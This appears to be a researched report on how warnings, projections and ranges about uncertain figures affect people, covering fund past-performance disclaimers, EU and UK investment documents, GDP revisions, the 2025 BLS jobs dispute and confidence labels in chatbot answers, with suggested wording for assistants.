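Weiss-Cohen and colleagues influenced people by telling them what to look at instead of past returns. Johnson and colleagues influenced them with a stronger warning, which denied that past returns matter, but had no success when they suggested an alternative. In an experiment with 200 people, they tested a message saying that, according to scientific research, index funds outperform managed funds over the long term. People responded to it much as they did to the SEC's warning, while the stronger warning made them less interested in the advertised fund.

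The results probably differ because of what participants could do with the advice. Those 200 people were rating a single advertised fund and had no index fund to choose instead. In the 60-choice experiments, both fees were on the screen, so anyone who believed the low-fee message could act on it. That also made the test easy, since the message almost told participants which fund to pick. The experiments show that people will follow simple advice about fees, but not that they stopped believing in winning streaks.

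The same message had a smaller effect when following it meant giving up a higher past return. Newall and Parker asked 1,003 people to choose one of four funds. The cheapest charged 0.5% a year and had returned 2%, while the most expensive charged 2% and had returned 8%. With the SEC's warning, 12.3% of people chose the cheapest fund and 43.1% chose the most expensive. With the low-fee message, still only 20.7% chose the cheapest fund, and 28.4% chose the most expensive.

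Newall and Parker also had more success when they stated fees as a ten-year dollar total instead of a yearly percentage. A 1% fee sounds small, but on $1,000 growing at 4% a year after fees, it costs about $149 over ten years.

### A review of 18 experiments on required messages

The SEC's warning is one of many messages that governments require sellers to include. *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reviews 18 experiments on such messages. It reports that the messages caused confusion in all 18, and were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions. In one experiment, high school boys were more likely to dive into the shallow end of a pool if they had seen a sign warning them not to.

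The review supports scepticism about standard warnings, but it can't settle whether a better warning about investments would work. None of its 18 experiments involved investments, and it leaves out Mercer and colleagues' study, published two years earlier. It also counts studies instead of combining their results, so an experiment with 24 men counts as much as one with 1,471 people. However, one disclaimer, which explained that two drug companies with similar names were unconnected, reduced the share of wrong answers from 58% to 46%.

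Green and Armstrong added their own experiment, which they ran for a court case about a disclaimer that Florida required of some dentists. When the better-qualified of two dentists had to include the disclaimer, 21% of people recommended the other dentist, compared with 13% when there was no disclaimer. With only about 100 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. The authors also oppose mandatory disclaimers on principle, because they regard free speech as an unconditional right.

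A warning about an investment may not change how people value the investment, even when they take the warning in. IR Magazine reports on an experiment in which people read a company's disappointing results along with its managers' optimistic forecasts. Readers who also saw a 120-word disclaimer were less enthusiastic about the company's future than those who didn't, but both groups valued the company at about the same amount.

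### What an assistant should write about a fund's return

If a user only wants to know how a fund did last year, an assistant should give the return, the period and whether fees have been deducted. Adding that past performance doesn't guarantee future results would be a needless caveat, because the user hasn't asked about the future.

A user who is choosing a fund needs more. The table compares sentences that an assistant could add to the return.

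| Sentence | What the user learns |
|---|---|
| "Past performance does not guarantee future results." | Very little, since most people already agree and still think the return is a useful guide |
| "Mutual funds can't do better than luck, so past performance is irrelevant." | That the return is a poor guide, but this is overstated, because expensive funds tend to go on doing worse |
| "Funds that beat similar funds one year generally don't keep doing so." | That this return is a poor reason to choose the fund |
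| "This fund charges 0.75% a year, and a similar one charges 0.10%." | Something better to compare |

The first sentence is a general disclaimer that fits every fund equally well. The third is also true of funds in general, but it corrects the mistake that the user is likely to make. The fourth gives them another way to choose. An assistant could combine the last two:

> The fund gained 18% in the year to 30 November 2026, after fees. Funds that beat similar funds one year generally don't keep doing so, so I wouldn't choose it because of that gain. Fees are a better way to compare similar funds. This one charges 0.75% a year. If you invested $10,000 in a similar fund that charges 0.10%, you would have about $1,040 more after ten years than in this one, assuming both earn 5.75% a year before fees.

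The assistant should make this comparison only if the funds hold similar investments. For example, it shouldn't use the comparison to steer someone from a bond fund into a cheaper share fund. If the user asks what the fund might earn, the assistant will need a range of possible returns, which some regulators require sellers to provide.

Taha's argument also affects what an assistant should mention unprompted. If a user asks which of two funds to buy and the assistant starts with last year's returns, the user will reasonably assume that those returns matter. The assistant could instead start with what each fund holds and charges, and give the returns if the user asks for them.

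An assistant run by a fund company may have to include the SEC's legend whenever it shows a return. The SEC doesn't prescribe exact words, so the company could add a sentence about how rarely winning funds repeat their success, but it has little commercial reason to do so when the return is good.

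## Projected investment returns in Europe and Britain

When a user asks what an investment might earn, a warning about past returns doesn't answer the question. The European Union requires sellers of many investments to publish projected amounts. Britain uses a risk score and a graph of past returns instead. American rules mostly bar brokers from sending projections to ordinary investors.

A projected return, like a mortgage rate that depends on a credit check, is a conditional figure. A lender can run the credit check next week, but nobody can check in advance how markets will do over the next five years. The most a seller or an assistant can do is show how much the projected return depends on market performance.

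### Four scenarios for the same investment

Since January 2018, EU law has required a key information document of up to three pages for "packaged retail and insurance-based investment products", or PRIIPs. These include investment funds, insurance policies with an investment element, and structured products, which pay out according to a formula linked to something like a share index. Most ordinary funds were exempt until the end of 2022. The document shows what an investor might get back in stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios.

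The European Supervisory Authorities' *Annex to Letter ESA 2020 19* (2020), a draft report by the EU's banking, insurance and markets supervisors, describes how the figures were originally calculated. A statistical model estimated a spread of possible outcomes from the investment's returns over the previous five years. The unfavourable scenario was the 10th percentile of those outcomes, so one in ten would be worse. The moderate scenario was the 50th percentile and the favourable one the 90th. The stress scenario used a separate method that assumed unusually turbulent markets.

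Leaving out some corrections for extreme returns, the model works roughly like this:

> Value after T years = amount invested × (1 + g)^T × exp(z × σ × √T)

In this formula, g is the typical yearly growth, σ is the yearly volatility, and z is −1.28, 0 or 1.28 for the 10th, 50th or 90th percentile. For a fund with 15% volatility held for five years, the last factor is 0.65, 1 or 1.54. The table applies the formula to €10,000 in an invented fund, once after five years of 5% growth and once after five years of 12% growth.

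| Scenario | Meaning | After 5% growth a year | After 12% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Very turbulent markets and no growth | €3,400 | €3,400 |
| Unfavourable | One outcome in ten is worse | €8,300 | €11,500 |
| Moderate | Half of outcomes are worse | €12,800 | €17,600 |
| Favourable | One outcome in ten is better | €19,600 | €27,100 |

The stress row shows the amount that one outcome in twenty would fall below if volatility jumped to 25%. A real document also gives amounts for one year and for the middle of the recommended holding period.

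### Why the figures were too high after good years

In the 12% column, even the unfavourable scenario shows a profit. The implied chance of losing money over five years is about 5%, compared with 23% in the 5% column. The fund's volatility is the same in both columns, and the only difference is that the 12% column follows a period when markets did well.

Five years is too short to measure a fund's typical growth. With 15% volatility, a five-year average has a standard error of 15% divided by the square root of 5, or about 6.7 percentage points. A fund whose typical growth is 5% will therefore show 12% or more over five years about one time in six, by luck alone. The model then used that lucky result as the fund's normal growth rate and added the usual ups and downs to it.

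The European Supervisory Authorities saw this when they tested the method on 775 funds. For every quarter from September 1990 to September 2014, they calculated the scenarios the document would have shown and compared them with the funds' actual returns over the next five years. After rising markets, favourable scenarios could exceed the highest return the funds had ever achieved. Unfavourable scenarios often showed investors getting back more than they had put in, which a reader could mistake for a guarantee. After falling markets, unfavourable scenarios were below the worst return on record. Actual returns should have fallen between the unfavourable and favourable scenarios 80% of the time, but they did not.

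One alternative was to give every fund in an asset class the same long-run growth rate. This would stop a recent boom from inflating the figures, but it would ignore how much similar funds differ. In one set of 19 comparable funds, the supervisors found five-year returns from −50% to about 300%, around a long-term average of 29%. They preferred to drop the model for ordinary funds and take the scenarios from each fund's own price history, or from a benchmark where that history was too short.

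Under the rules that took effect in January 2023, the unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios for most funds are now the worst, middle and best results from at least ten years of history, and the document says when each one occurred. An investor can look up what was happening then, which is harder with a percentile from a model. But ten years contain only two five-year periods that don't overlap, so a long boom can still make the worst case look mild.

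### Testing ten versions on 7,684 people

While the supervisors worked on the numbers, the European Commission paid the research firm DevStat to test how the document presents them. The Commission's *Consumer testing services* (2020) reports on 7,684 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden who make or share their household's financial decisions. The test used eleven invented products and ten versions of the document. Three versions covered the three funds, three covered the four structured products, and four covered the four insurance products.

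Each product type had a version with the original four scenarios. A "probabilistic" version showed results only for the end of the holding period, replaced the stress scenario with a guaranteed minimum, and stated how many times out of 100 the result would fall below each of the other scenarios. The remaining versions added to the probabilistic one: a graph of ten years of past returns for funds, a simpler or more complex graph for insurance products, and worked examples of good and bad outcomes for structured products.

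Participants chose between pairs of products, then answered questions about them. The table gives the share of correct answers for funds.

| Task | Original | Probabilistic | Probabilistic with past returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two funds | 72.3% | 75.1% | 73.3% |
| Pick the fund with less predictable returns | 29.1% | 25.2% | 25.3% |
| Pick the fund with higher expected returns | 56.6% | 56.1% | 53.4% |
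| Say which fund guarantees your money back | 24.0% | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| Say how often the result would be below the unfavourable scenario | 11.8% | 28.0% | 27.4% |
| Say how often it would be above the favourable scenario | 13.7% | 22.9% | 22.7% |

The Commission's report describes the investment choices as generally good. The differences between versions in the first row could be due to chance, and the results were similar for structured products (68% to 71%) and insurance products (71% to 75%). However, people who choose between two products at random are right half the time. If everyone who didn't know which fund was better guessed, then about half of the participants or fewer knew the answer, depending on the version.

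Most people also couldn't tell which product was riskier. For funds, wrong answers about predictability outnumbered right ones by at least two to one in every version. People did better with structured products, but only 35% to 38% picked the less predictable one.

Including the odds helped a small minority of people. The original version didn't contain them, so the 11.8% and 13.7% of people who answered correctly were guessing. The probabilistic version gave the number of results below each scenario, and the share of people who could repeat that number rose by 16 percentage points. To say how many results would be above the favourable scenario, people had to subtract from 100, and the share who answered correctly rose by only 9 points. DevStat treats those 9 points as the share who really understood the odds for funds, and puts the share at 4% for structured products and 11% for insurance.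 An assistant can spare the user the subtraction by giving the odds of the event they care about, which is usually losing money.

The probabilistic version changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which change helped people recognise a guarantee. The new row showing the guaranteed minimum is the most likely reason, because it more or less contains the answer.

Extra material sometimes led to worse choices. The more complex graph for insurance products lowered the share of people who chose the better product by 4.5 percentage points compared with the probabilistic version alone, and the worked examples for structured products lowered it by about 3 percentage points. Among people who saw the graph of past returns for a fund, 66% agreed that nobody can accurately predict future returns from the past, but only 32% rejected the idea that a fund with many good years behind it has a better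 than average chance of making money.

The version of the document may matter more when people compare different types of product. In a choice between a fund and an insurance product, 55% of the people most afraid of losses picked the product more likely to lose money when they saw the original versions. This fell to between 29% and 39% when past returns were added to both documents. But the report found no general pattern across such comparisons, and each involved only a few hundred people.

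Nobody in the test invested real money. DevStat also removed 4,678 people for rushing, so the results come from people who read more carefully than many real customers do.

### What the supervisors did with the results

The supervisors concluded that the table of scenarios might not need to change much, "provided that appropriate figures are shown". They thought the gains from the probabilistic version might be too small to matter, and they saw no case for the worked examples. Their reading is reasonable, because changing the growth rate moved the unfavourable figure for the invented fund from €8,300 to €11,500, while none of the versions had much effect on which of two similar products people chose.

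They also took the test as support for showing past returns alongside the scenarios, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. People who saw past returns for funds answered a larger share of all the questions correctly, but they had extra questions about past returns, including the one that 66% got right. On the questions about odds, which both groups answered, they did no better than people who saw only the probabilistic version.

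The supervisors had proposed three other presentations, but the Commission left them out of the test because of doubts about whether they were legal and practical. The test also didn't cover a point that consumer experts made at a meeting in December 2019, that an estimate with several decimal places looks more accurate than it is.

On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament approved changes it had already agreed with member states' governments to the document. The changes make risks, expected returns and costs more visible, according to the *Plenary round-up* (2026) from EPRS, the Parliament's research service. *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a press release from Renew Europe, the lead negotiator's political group, says the document will get a "Product at a glance" section in simpler terms. The Parliament rejected a companion law that would have made social media influencers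 disclose their deals with the companies whose investments they promote.

### Britain's risk score and ten-year graph

Britain inherited the EU document when it left the bloc, but in 2022 the FCA removed the numerical scenarios and had firms describe in words what could affect returns. The FCA is now replacing the whole document with a "product summary" that firms can largely design themselves. The FCA's *Supporting informed decision making* (2025), also known as PS25/20, contains the final rules. Firms have been able to use the summary since 6 April 2026 and must use it from 8 June 2027.

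The new rules on risk, return and past performance standardise a score from 1 to 10 but don't bring back the scenarios. Firms must accompany the score with a short description of the product's risks and potential returns. The score depends mainly on volatility over ten years. A product with volatility below 0.5% scores 1, one between 12% and 16% scores 6, and one at 50% or more scores 10. The invented fund, with volatility of 15%, would score 6.

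Firms have to raise the score for risks that volatility doesn't measure. If investors may have trouble getting their money out, for instance, the score generally goes up by at least one. A product that can lose investors more than they put in always scores 10. Firms may lower a score only cautiously, and only if the product protects at least 90% of the investment or the calculation doesn't represent its overall risk.

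Past returns appear as a line graph of what £10,000 would have become over the last ten years, with a point for every month and usually a benchmark. The FCA had planned to require only quarterly points, but respondents objected that these would hide some of the ups and downs. A product with as little as three months of history can show a graph, as long as the firm states prominently that the graph may not be representative of the longer term.

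During the changeover, an assistant should always give the scale along with the score. The invented fund would probably score 4 out of 7 in an EU document and 6 out of 10 in a British one. A user who heard only "4" and "6" could easily think they meant different levels of risk.

### Can a risk warning be too strong?

The FCA renamed its risk score the "risk and return score" after respondents asked for more balance. It says that product information should not "inadvertently deter" consumers "from investing by overemphasising the potential risks". Some respondents worried that funds following the S&P 500 would score 6 and look riskier than they are. The FCA kept the bands because even investments that people consider safe carry risks they need to know about.

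The concern makes sense, because people scared away from a fund have to put their money elsewhere. Suppose they keep £10,000 in a savings account that pays 2% a year while prices rise by 3%. After five years, the money will buy what about £9,500 buys today. That loss is nearly certain, yet no warning label covers it. Respondents asked the FCA to require a second scale for this risk, but the FCA left the matter to the firms that sell the products.

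There is less evidence that risk information deters people. PS25/20 gives no figure for how many people a high score puts off, and the FCA shares the government's aim of getting more people to invest. Renew Europe, which has a similar aim, says that over 70% of people in the EU have never made a financial investment. In its account, some of them see investing as risky and others don't realise that it is open to them. A gentler warning would help only those who see it as risky.

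The new name could also mislead users, who might read a 9 as a promise of better returns than a 6, although the score measures volatility and doesn't estimate returns. An assistant can avoid this by saying what the number measures, as in "6 out of 10, mainly because its value has gone up and down a lot over the past ten years".

### American limits on projections

The rule for American brokers is nearly the opposite of the EU's. As of 2025, FINRA's Rule 2210 barred them from predicting or projecting an investment's performance in communications with ordinary investors, or implying that past performance would recur. They could still illustrate a mathematical principle, such as how $10,000 grows at 5% a year, if they didn't present this as a forecast for a particular investment. They could also include a price target in a research report, under certain conditions.

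The most important exception for an assistant covers interactive tools that simulate the likelihood of different investment outcomes. Under Rule 2214, a firm that offers one must describe its method, main assumptions and limitations, and explain that the results are hypothetical and may vary with each use and over time. A chatbot that runs such a simulation might qualify, but one that simply writes "this fund should return about 8%" would be making a prediction that Rule 2210 forbids.

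A separate SEC rule, adopted in December 2020, allows investment advisers to show projections only if they have procedures to make sure the projections are relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals. The SEC said at the time that advisers generally couldn't meet this condition in advertisements for a mass audience.

FINRA proposed in 2023 to allow projections for institutions and some wealthy investors, and the ban may loosen further. A firm should check the current rule before building an assistant around these limits.

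### Whether to give a number, and what to attach to it

The case for giving projections is that people make their own if they don't get any. In the experiments on past returns, people favoured winning streaks despite the warning. A range that includes a loss at least shows them that the streak could end. Unlike the phrase "returns may vary", it also gives them figures to plan with.

A projection is only as reliable as its growth assumption, and an official-looking table can make a poor assumption seem credible. The early EU documents had this effect after good years, when investors were probably already too optimistic. Adding probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because few people understand them and they come from the same assumption.

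The Commission's test can't show whether people choose better with projections, because all ten versions contained projected amounts. To find out, researchers would need to compare these versions with one that has none, such as the British summary.

Until somebody does, an assistant that may legally give projections should do so when a user asks for one, but should not volunteer them as a reason to buy. It should give a range instead of a point estimate, and say where the growth rate comes from and what happens if it is lower. For the invented fund, it could write:

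> If you invest €10,000 for five years, you might end up with about €12,800. There's roughly a one in four chance of getting back less than you put in, and a one in ten chance of getting back less than €8,300. I've assumed that the fund typically grows by 5% a year after costs, which is not a forecast from the fund. If it grows by 3%, the chance of a loss is about one in three. These amounts don't allow for inflation.

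The assistant should include the 3% case, even though it adds a sentence, because it shows the user which part of the answer is least certain. If the fund's document contains scenarios, the assistant can quote those instead, with the document's date and the years each scenario comes from. Whenever it gives the moderate amount, it should also give the unfavourable one, and if that is a profit, it should add that the profit is not guaranteed.

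## First estimates of GDP and other official statistics

Unlike a projected return, a first estimate of GDP covers a quarter that is already over, but statisticians will still revise it. Researchers have tested how to explain this to the public, and whether explaining it makes people trust the statistics less.

### What a reported 1.5% means

In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) revises its growth figures when it receives new information or improves its methods. According to Galvão and Mitchell's *Communicating Data Uncertainty* (2022), the ONS reconciles each figure with fuller data in two annual rounds within four years. Revisions after that mostly reflect changes in method.

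For the quarters from 1993 to early 2013, revisions made over the next four years to the first estimate of annual growth had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Galvão and Mitchell assume that revisions follow a bell curve and are equally likely to go up or down. The table applies this to a first estimate of 1.5%.

| Chance that the revised figure is in the range | Range |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2% to 1.8% |
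| 60% | 0.8% to 2.2% |
| 90% | 0.2% to 2.8% |

On the same assumptions, the revised figure has about a 5% chance of still rounding to 1.5% and about a 3% chance of showing that the economy shrank. The Bank of England's 2018 forecast of growth one quarter ahead had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so estimates of recent growth were about 70% as uncertain as that forecast.

These ranges cover only errors that later revisions correct. If a survey has a lasting weakness, the revised figure may be wrong too. Revisions also tend to be larger when the economy is entering or leaving a recession, so a range based on a 20-year average will probably be too narrow at those times.

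### Telling the public about revisions

In research funded by the ONS, Galvão and Mitchell tested several ways of presenting this uncertainty. In November 2018, they showed 3,045 British adults the latest ONS figure, growth of 1.5% over the year. In August 2020, they repeated the experiment with 4,201 people and a much more unusual figure, a fall of 21.7% during the pandemic.

The researchers randomly divided people into groups of about 500. The control group saw only the point estimate, worded much like an ONS press release. Other groups saw "about" before the number, or "about" with a warning that the estimate "is likely to be revised as updated information becomes available". Three more groups saw this warning with either a 60% range, a shaded strip or a bell curve. The strip and the curve marked the 30%, 60% and 90% ranges. In 2020, they added a warning about collecting data under lockdown,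 as well as a chart, designed by the ONS, with ranges around its past estimates.

People then gave the highest and lowest growth figures that would not surprise them. They also picked one of seven options for the chance that growth was within 0.3 points of the estimate. The correct answer was 30%.

| Version | Average width of people's range, 2018 | 2020 | Chose 30%, 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
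| Point estimate only | 2.8 points | 12.0 points | 10% | 10% |
| "About" | 2.4 | 11.6 | 9% | 12% |
| "About" and likely to be revised | 2.9 | 11.4 | 10% | 14% |
| 60% range | 3.4 | 8.5 | 14% | 17% |
| Shaded strip | 2.7 | 8.4 | 13% | 13% |
| Bell curve | 5.1 | 10.2 | 13% | 17% |
| Lockdown warning | Not tested | 11.4 | Not tested | 12% |
| Chart of past estimates | Not tested | 10.4 | Not tested | 15% |

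Galvão and Mitchell conclude that most people don't take GDP figures at face value, because the control group on average thought the 1.5% figure had only about a 50% chance of being exactly right. But if "exactly" means to one decimal place, the chance was about 5%, so the group was still far too confident.

The numerical versions brought people's expectations closer to past revisions than the verbal ones did. In 2018, half of those in the control group who answered gave a range of one point or less, and the bell curve made people expect larger revisions. In 2020, the 60% range and the strip made them expect smaller ones. It is less clear that this second change was an improvement, because the researchers used the same 0.8 points in both years although they expected the pandemic to cause larger revisions than usual.

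The gains were also small. At best, 17% of people chose the correct probability, compared with the 14% expected from picking at random. About a third of people didn't give a usable range.

To find out whether the warnings damaged trust, the researchers asked people why the ONS revises its estimates. In the control group, 26% of people in 2018 and 22% in 2020 blamed vested interests at the ONS or in government, and 10% and 12% blamed mistakes at the ONS. None of the other versions changed these shares by more than three percentage points, and the differences could be due to chance. This is only indirect evidence about trust, because the survey measured trust in the ONS before people saw the figure but not afterwards. With groups of 500, the survey could also have missed a real change of about five points.

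People who hadn't heard of the ONS, didn't trust it or didn't know what GDP measures benefited least from the warnings. About half of the participants couldn't say what GDP measures. The numerical versions did little or nothing to make this group's estimates of the odds more accurate, and the verbal versions made them less accurate. However, the warnings did make these people more likely to attribute revisions to new information. A user who seems new to the subject may therefore need to hear why the figure changes as well as by how much.

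### A range or a vague caveat

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) measured trust more directly, in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some participants saw only this number. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

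| Average rating | No uncertainty stated | Range | Vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number (1–7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report (1–7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The vague caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point, while the 0.21-point drop with the range could be due to chance. Only the vague caveat made people trust the writers less.

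The caveat contained the word "uncertainty" and the range didn't, so this isn't purely a comparison of numbers with words. A later experiment with 1,200 people included a softer sentence that mentioned "a range around this figure" instead of uncertainty. The softer sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.37 points, which could be due to chance, while the explicit caveat lowered it by about half a point. Some of the loss of trust may therefore come from the word "uncertainty" itself.

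In the same experiment, the format of a range affected trust in the number. A news story reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" in brackets barely affected trust, but replacing the 116,000 with the range lowered trust by about half a point. So did writing "±99,000", although that format didn't clearly lower trust in a fourth experiment, about migration. Adding only "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it didn't make the number seem less certain either.

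The width of the range made little difference. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of the unemployment range for some people and doubled it for others. People didn't find the number significantly more uncertain when the range was wider. They trusted the number and its source slightly more with the narrow range than with the original one, but trust with the widest range didn't differ clearly from either.

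People had little basis for judging the ranges, because the text didn't give the chance that the true number was inside them. All three ranges were valid descriptions of the same estimate. The narrow one had a 68% chance of containing the true number, the original 95% and the wide one 99.99%. Without that percentage, a reader can't tell whether a narrow range reflects a precise estimate or is likely to miss the true number.

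The fourth experiment used a nationally representative sample of 1,050 people and figures on migration from the EU, a more divisive subject. The vague caveat again lowered trust in the number, from 3.90 to 3.28, but the ranges did not clearly lower it. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less in general, but they didn't react differently to the uncertainty.

For the fifth experiment, the researchers worked with BBC News on a real article about unemployment, published on 15 October 2019. They randomly showed readers a rate of "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers included in the results, those who saw the range found the figure slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. All 1,531 had volunteered for a survey, and about three-quarters were men. No version of the article included the vague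 caveat, so the experiment didn't test whether that caveat would damage trust in a real news story.

When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the first four experiments, they found that the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague caveat lowered it by 0.55. The caveat also lowered trust in the source by 0.21, while the range hardly lowered it. A small loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since people who learn that it could be far off should rely on it less, but they have less reason to distrust a source for admitting this.

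### Does admitting uncertainty damage trust?

Osman, Heath and Löfstedt argue that the drive for more transparency about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good" (quoted in van der Bles et al.).

Larger replications give this view little support when it comes to ranges. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. Trust in the source fell by 0.12 with the caveat but did not clearly change with the range.

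In a second study, Kerr and colleagues compared how 2,309 people in Britain responded to a figure for current COVID-19 deaths and a forecast for the following week. People considered the forecast less certain, but adding a range didn't clearly lower their trust in either figure. The vague caveat again lowered trust in the numbers, though not in the people who produced them.

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. The result was null in 23 of them. Most used invented situations without real communicators, so they may not show how people react to an agency they already distrust.

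Some studies, however, have found that showing uncertainty reduces trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people trusted scientists less when a forecast of COVID-19 deaths was given as a range. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, which reports on parallel trials in Norway and the US, found that adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made Norwegians trust the information less. The drop in the US was smaller and could be due to chance. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026), blurring map symbols reduced trust when it showed high uncertainty, but did not clearly reduce it when it showed low uncertainty.

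People's existing beliefs may explain some of this disagreement. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two US experiments, on COVID-19 vaccines and extreme weather. Admitting uncertainty lowered people's trust when the evidence matched their beliefs and raised it when the evidence contradicted them. These effects can cancel out in an average. They appeared with verbal caveats that explained why the evidence was uncertain, so they don't contradict the finding that attitudes to immigration made no difference.

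Most of these experiments also measure trust before anything changes, so they don't show how people react when a publisher revises a figure as expected. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, gave people either a confident or an uncertain announcement about a vaccine, and later told them that the vaccine worked less well than expected. According to a review by two Canadian government researchers, Gretton and Mastroianni's *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025), trust in the government's representative fell less among people who had heard the uncertain version. That version contained both a range and an explanation, so it isn't clear which one helped.

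*When evidence changes*, an 800-person experiment by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, also found that communicating uncertainty protects trust when findings change. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on the effect of repeating such warnings over time, as a statistics agency has to do every month.

The critics have a point about vague caveats, but the case against ranges is weak. Leaving out the uncertainty may preserve slightly more trust when a figure is first published, but the source risks losing more trust than that when it revises the figure.

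### The US jobs figures of August 2025

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to PBS's *Trump seeks to fire Bureau of Labor Statistics director*. It lowered June's increase from 147,000 to 14,000. President Trump called the revision "a major mistake" and ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, Axios reported in *Amid Trump orders to fire BLS commissioner* (2025). He then wrote that the day's figures were "RIGGED" to make him and other Republicans look bad, according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025).

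William Beach, McEntarfer's predecessor, suggested a more ordinary explanation for the revisions. He said that about 68% of surveyed firms respond each month and that the revisions probably came from firms that had replied late (Talking Points Memo, *In Firing the BLS Chief, Trump Escalates His Administration's War on Data*). The commissioner also has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before publication, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025).

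BLS had disclosed all of this. Every monthly jobs report revises the previous two months, and its technical notes give a sampling error of more than 100,000 jobs either way for the monthly change. In the August report, BLS said the revisions were larger than normal and explained that revisions come from late replies and updated seasonal adjustments. But most people heard the 147,000 figure in July without a margin of error.

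Revising the figures was routine. This revision was unusually large, but it had precedents. Econbrowser's *What Other BLS Commissioners Should've Been Fired* (2025) looked at earlier two-month revisions, adjusted for the size of the workforce, and concluded that by Trump's standard six earlier commissioners should also have been fired.

The revision also looked worse because news reports usually focus on the monthly change in jobs, which is a small difference between two very large numbers. Axios' *Trump firing of BLS head imperils trust in economic data* (2025) points out that BLS is really trying to estimate the total number of jobs. The revision lowered its estimate of that total for June by 0.16%, from 159.724 million to 159.466 million, but lowered its estimate of that month's increase by 90%.

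After McEntarfer's dismissal, her deputy, William Wiatrowski, became acting head of the bureau, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump removes official overseeing jobs data* (2025). BLS continued to revise its figures, and in September 2025, after comparing its survey with fuller tax records, it announced a preliminary cut of 911,000 to its count of jobs for March of that year.

The week after the dismissal, Trump again called the August report rigged, according to Talking Points Memo. He also accused McEntarfer of manipulating jobs figures to hurt him in the 2024 election, a claim the fact-checking site PolitiFact debunked.

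A better caveat in July would have given people an innocent explanation before they heard the accusation. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which telling people beforehand to expect changes in COVID-19 guidance limited the damage to experts' credibility. A caveat wouldn't persuade everyone, though. About a quarter of Galvão and Mitchell's control group blamed vested interests for GDP revisions, and no wording clearly reduced that share.

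### What an assistant can add to a first estimate

An assistant reporting a first estimate should keep the point estimate, add a range, and say how likely the revised figure is to fall inside it. For the British figure, it could write:

> The first official estimate is that the UK economy grew by 1.5% over the past year. The statistics office will revise this as fuller data arrive. Past revisions suggest a 60% chance that the figure will end up between 0.8% and 2.2%.

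Whether the user needs the range depends on the question. If they ask whether growth was faster than the previous year's 1.3%, the assistant should include the range, because a difference of 0.2 percentage points is much smaller than a typical revision. If they only ask whether the economy grew, the assistant can answer "yes, by 1.5% on the first estimate". If the assistant has no record of past revisions, it should say which estimate it is quoting and when the next one is due, instead of just saying "this figure is uncertain".

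A user may also ask about a revision after it has happened. In August 2025, somebody who had read the accusations might have asked whether BLS got June wrong. An assistant could have replied:

> The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that employers added 147,000 jobs in June, and now estimates 14,000. It revises each month's figure twice, mainly because some employers reply late. The downward revisions for May and June were larger than usual and show that hiring was much weaker than it first appeared, though they lowered the estimate of total US jobs by only 0.16%.

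The last sentence is as important as the 0.16% figure, because without it the assistant would be playing down a revision that changed most people's view of the economy.

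## Caveats and disclaimers in AI answers

Readers trust an official statistic almost as much with a range as without one, but they trust it less when it comes with a vague caveat. In AI answers, researchers have tested confidence labels, hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", and fixed disclaimers. People respond to some of these, but often don't make better decisions as a result. Nearly all of the experiments concern whether an answer is correct, rather than whether a correct answer will stay correct.

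### A confidence label on one answer

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 American AI users. Four of the six researchers were working at Meta, which has its own chatbot. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer was right. They also varied what came with it: nothing, a label reading high or low confidence, the same label in a bubble, a figure of 85% or 30%, icons for sources, or icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

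Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The randomly assigned confidence label affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. The wrong answers included advice to water a plant every day and a drug dose about three times the maximum.

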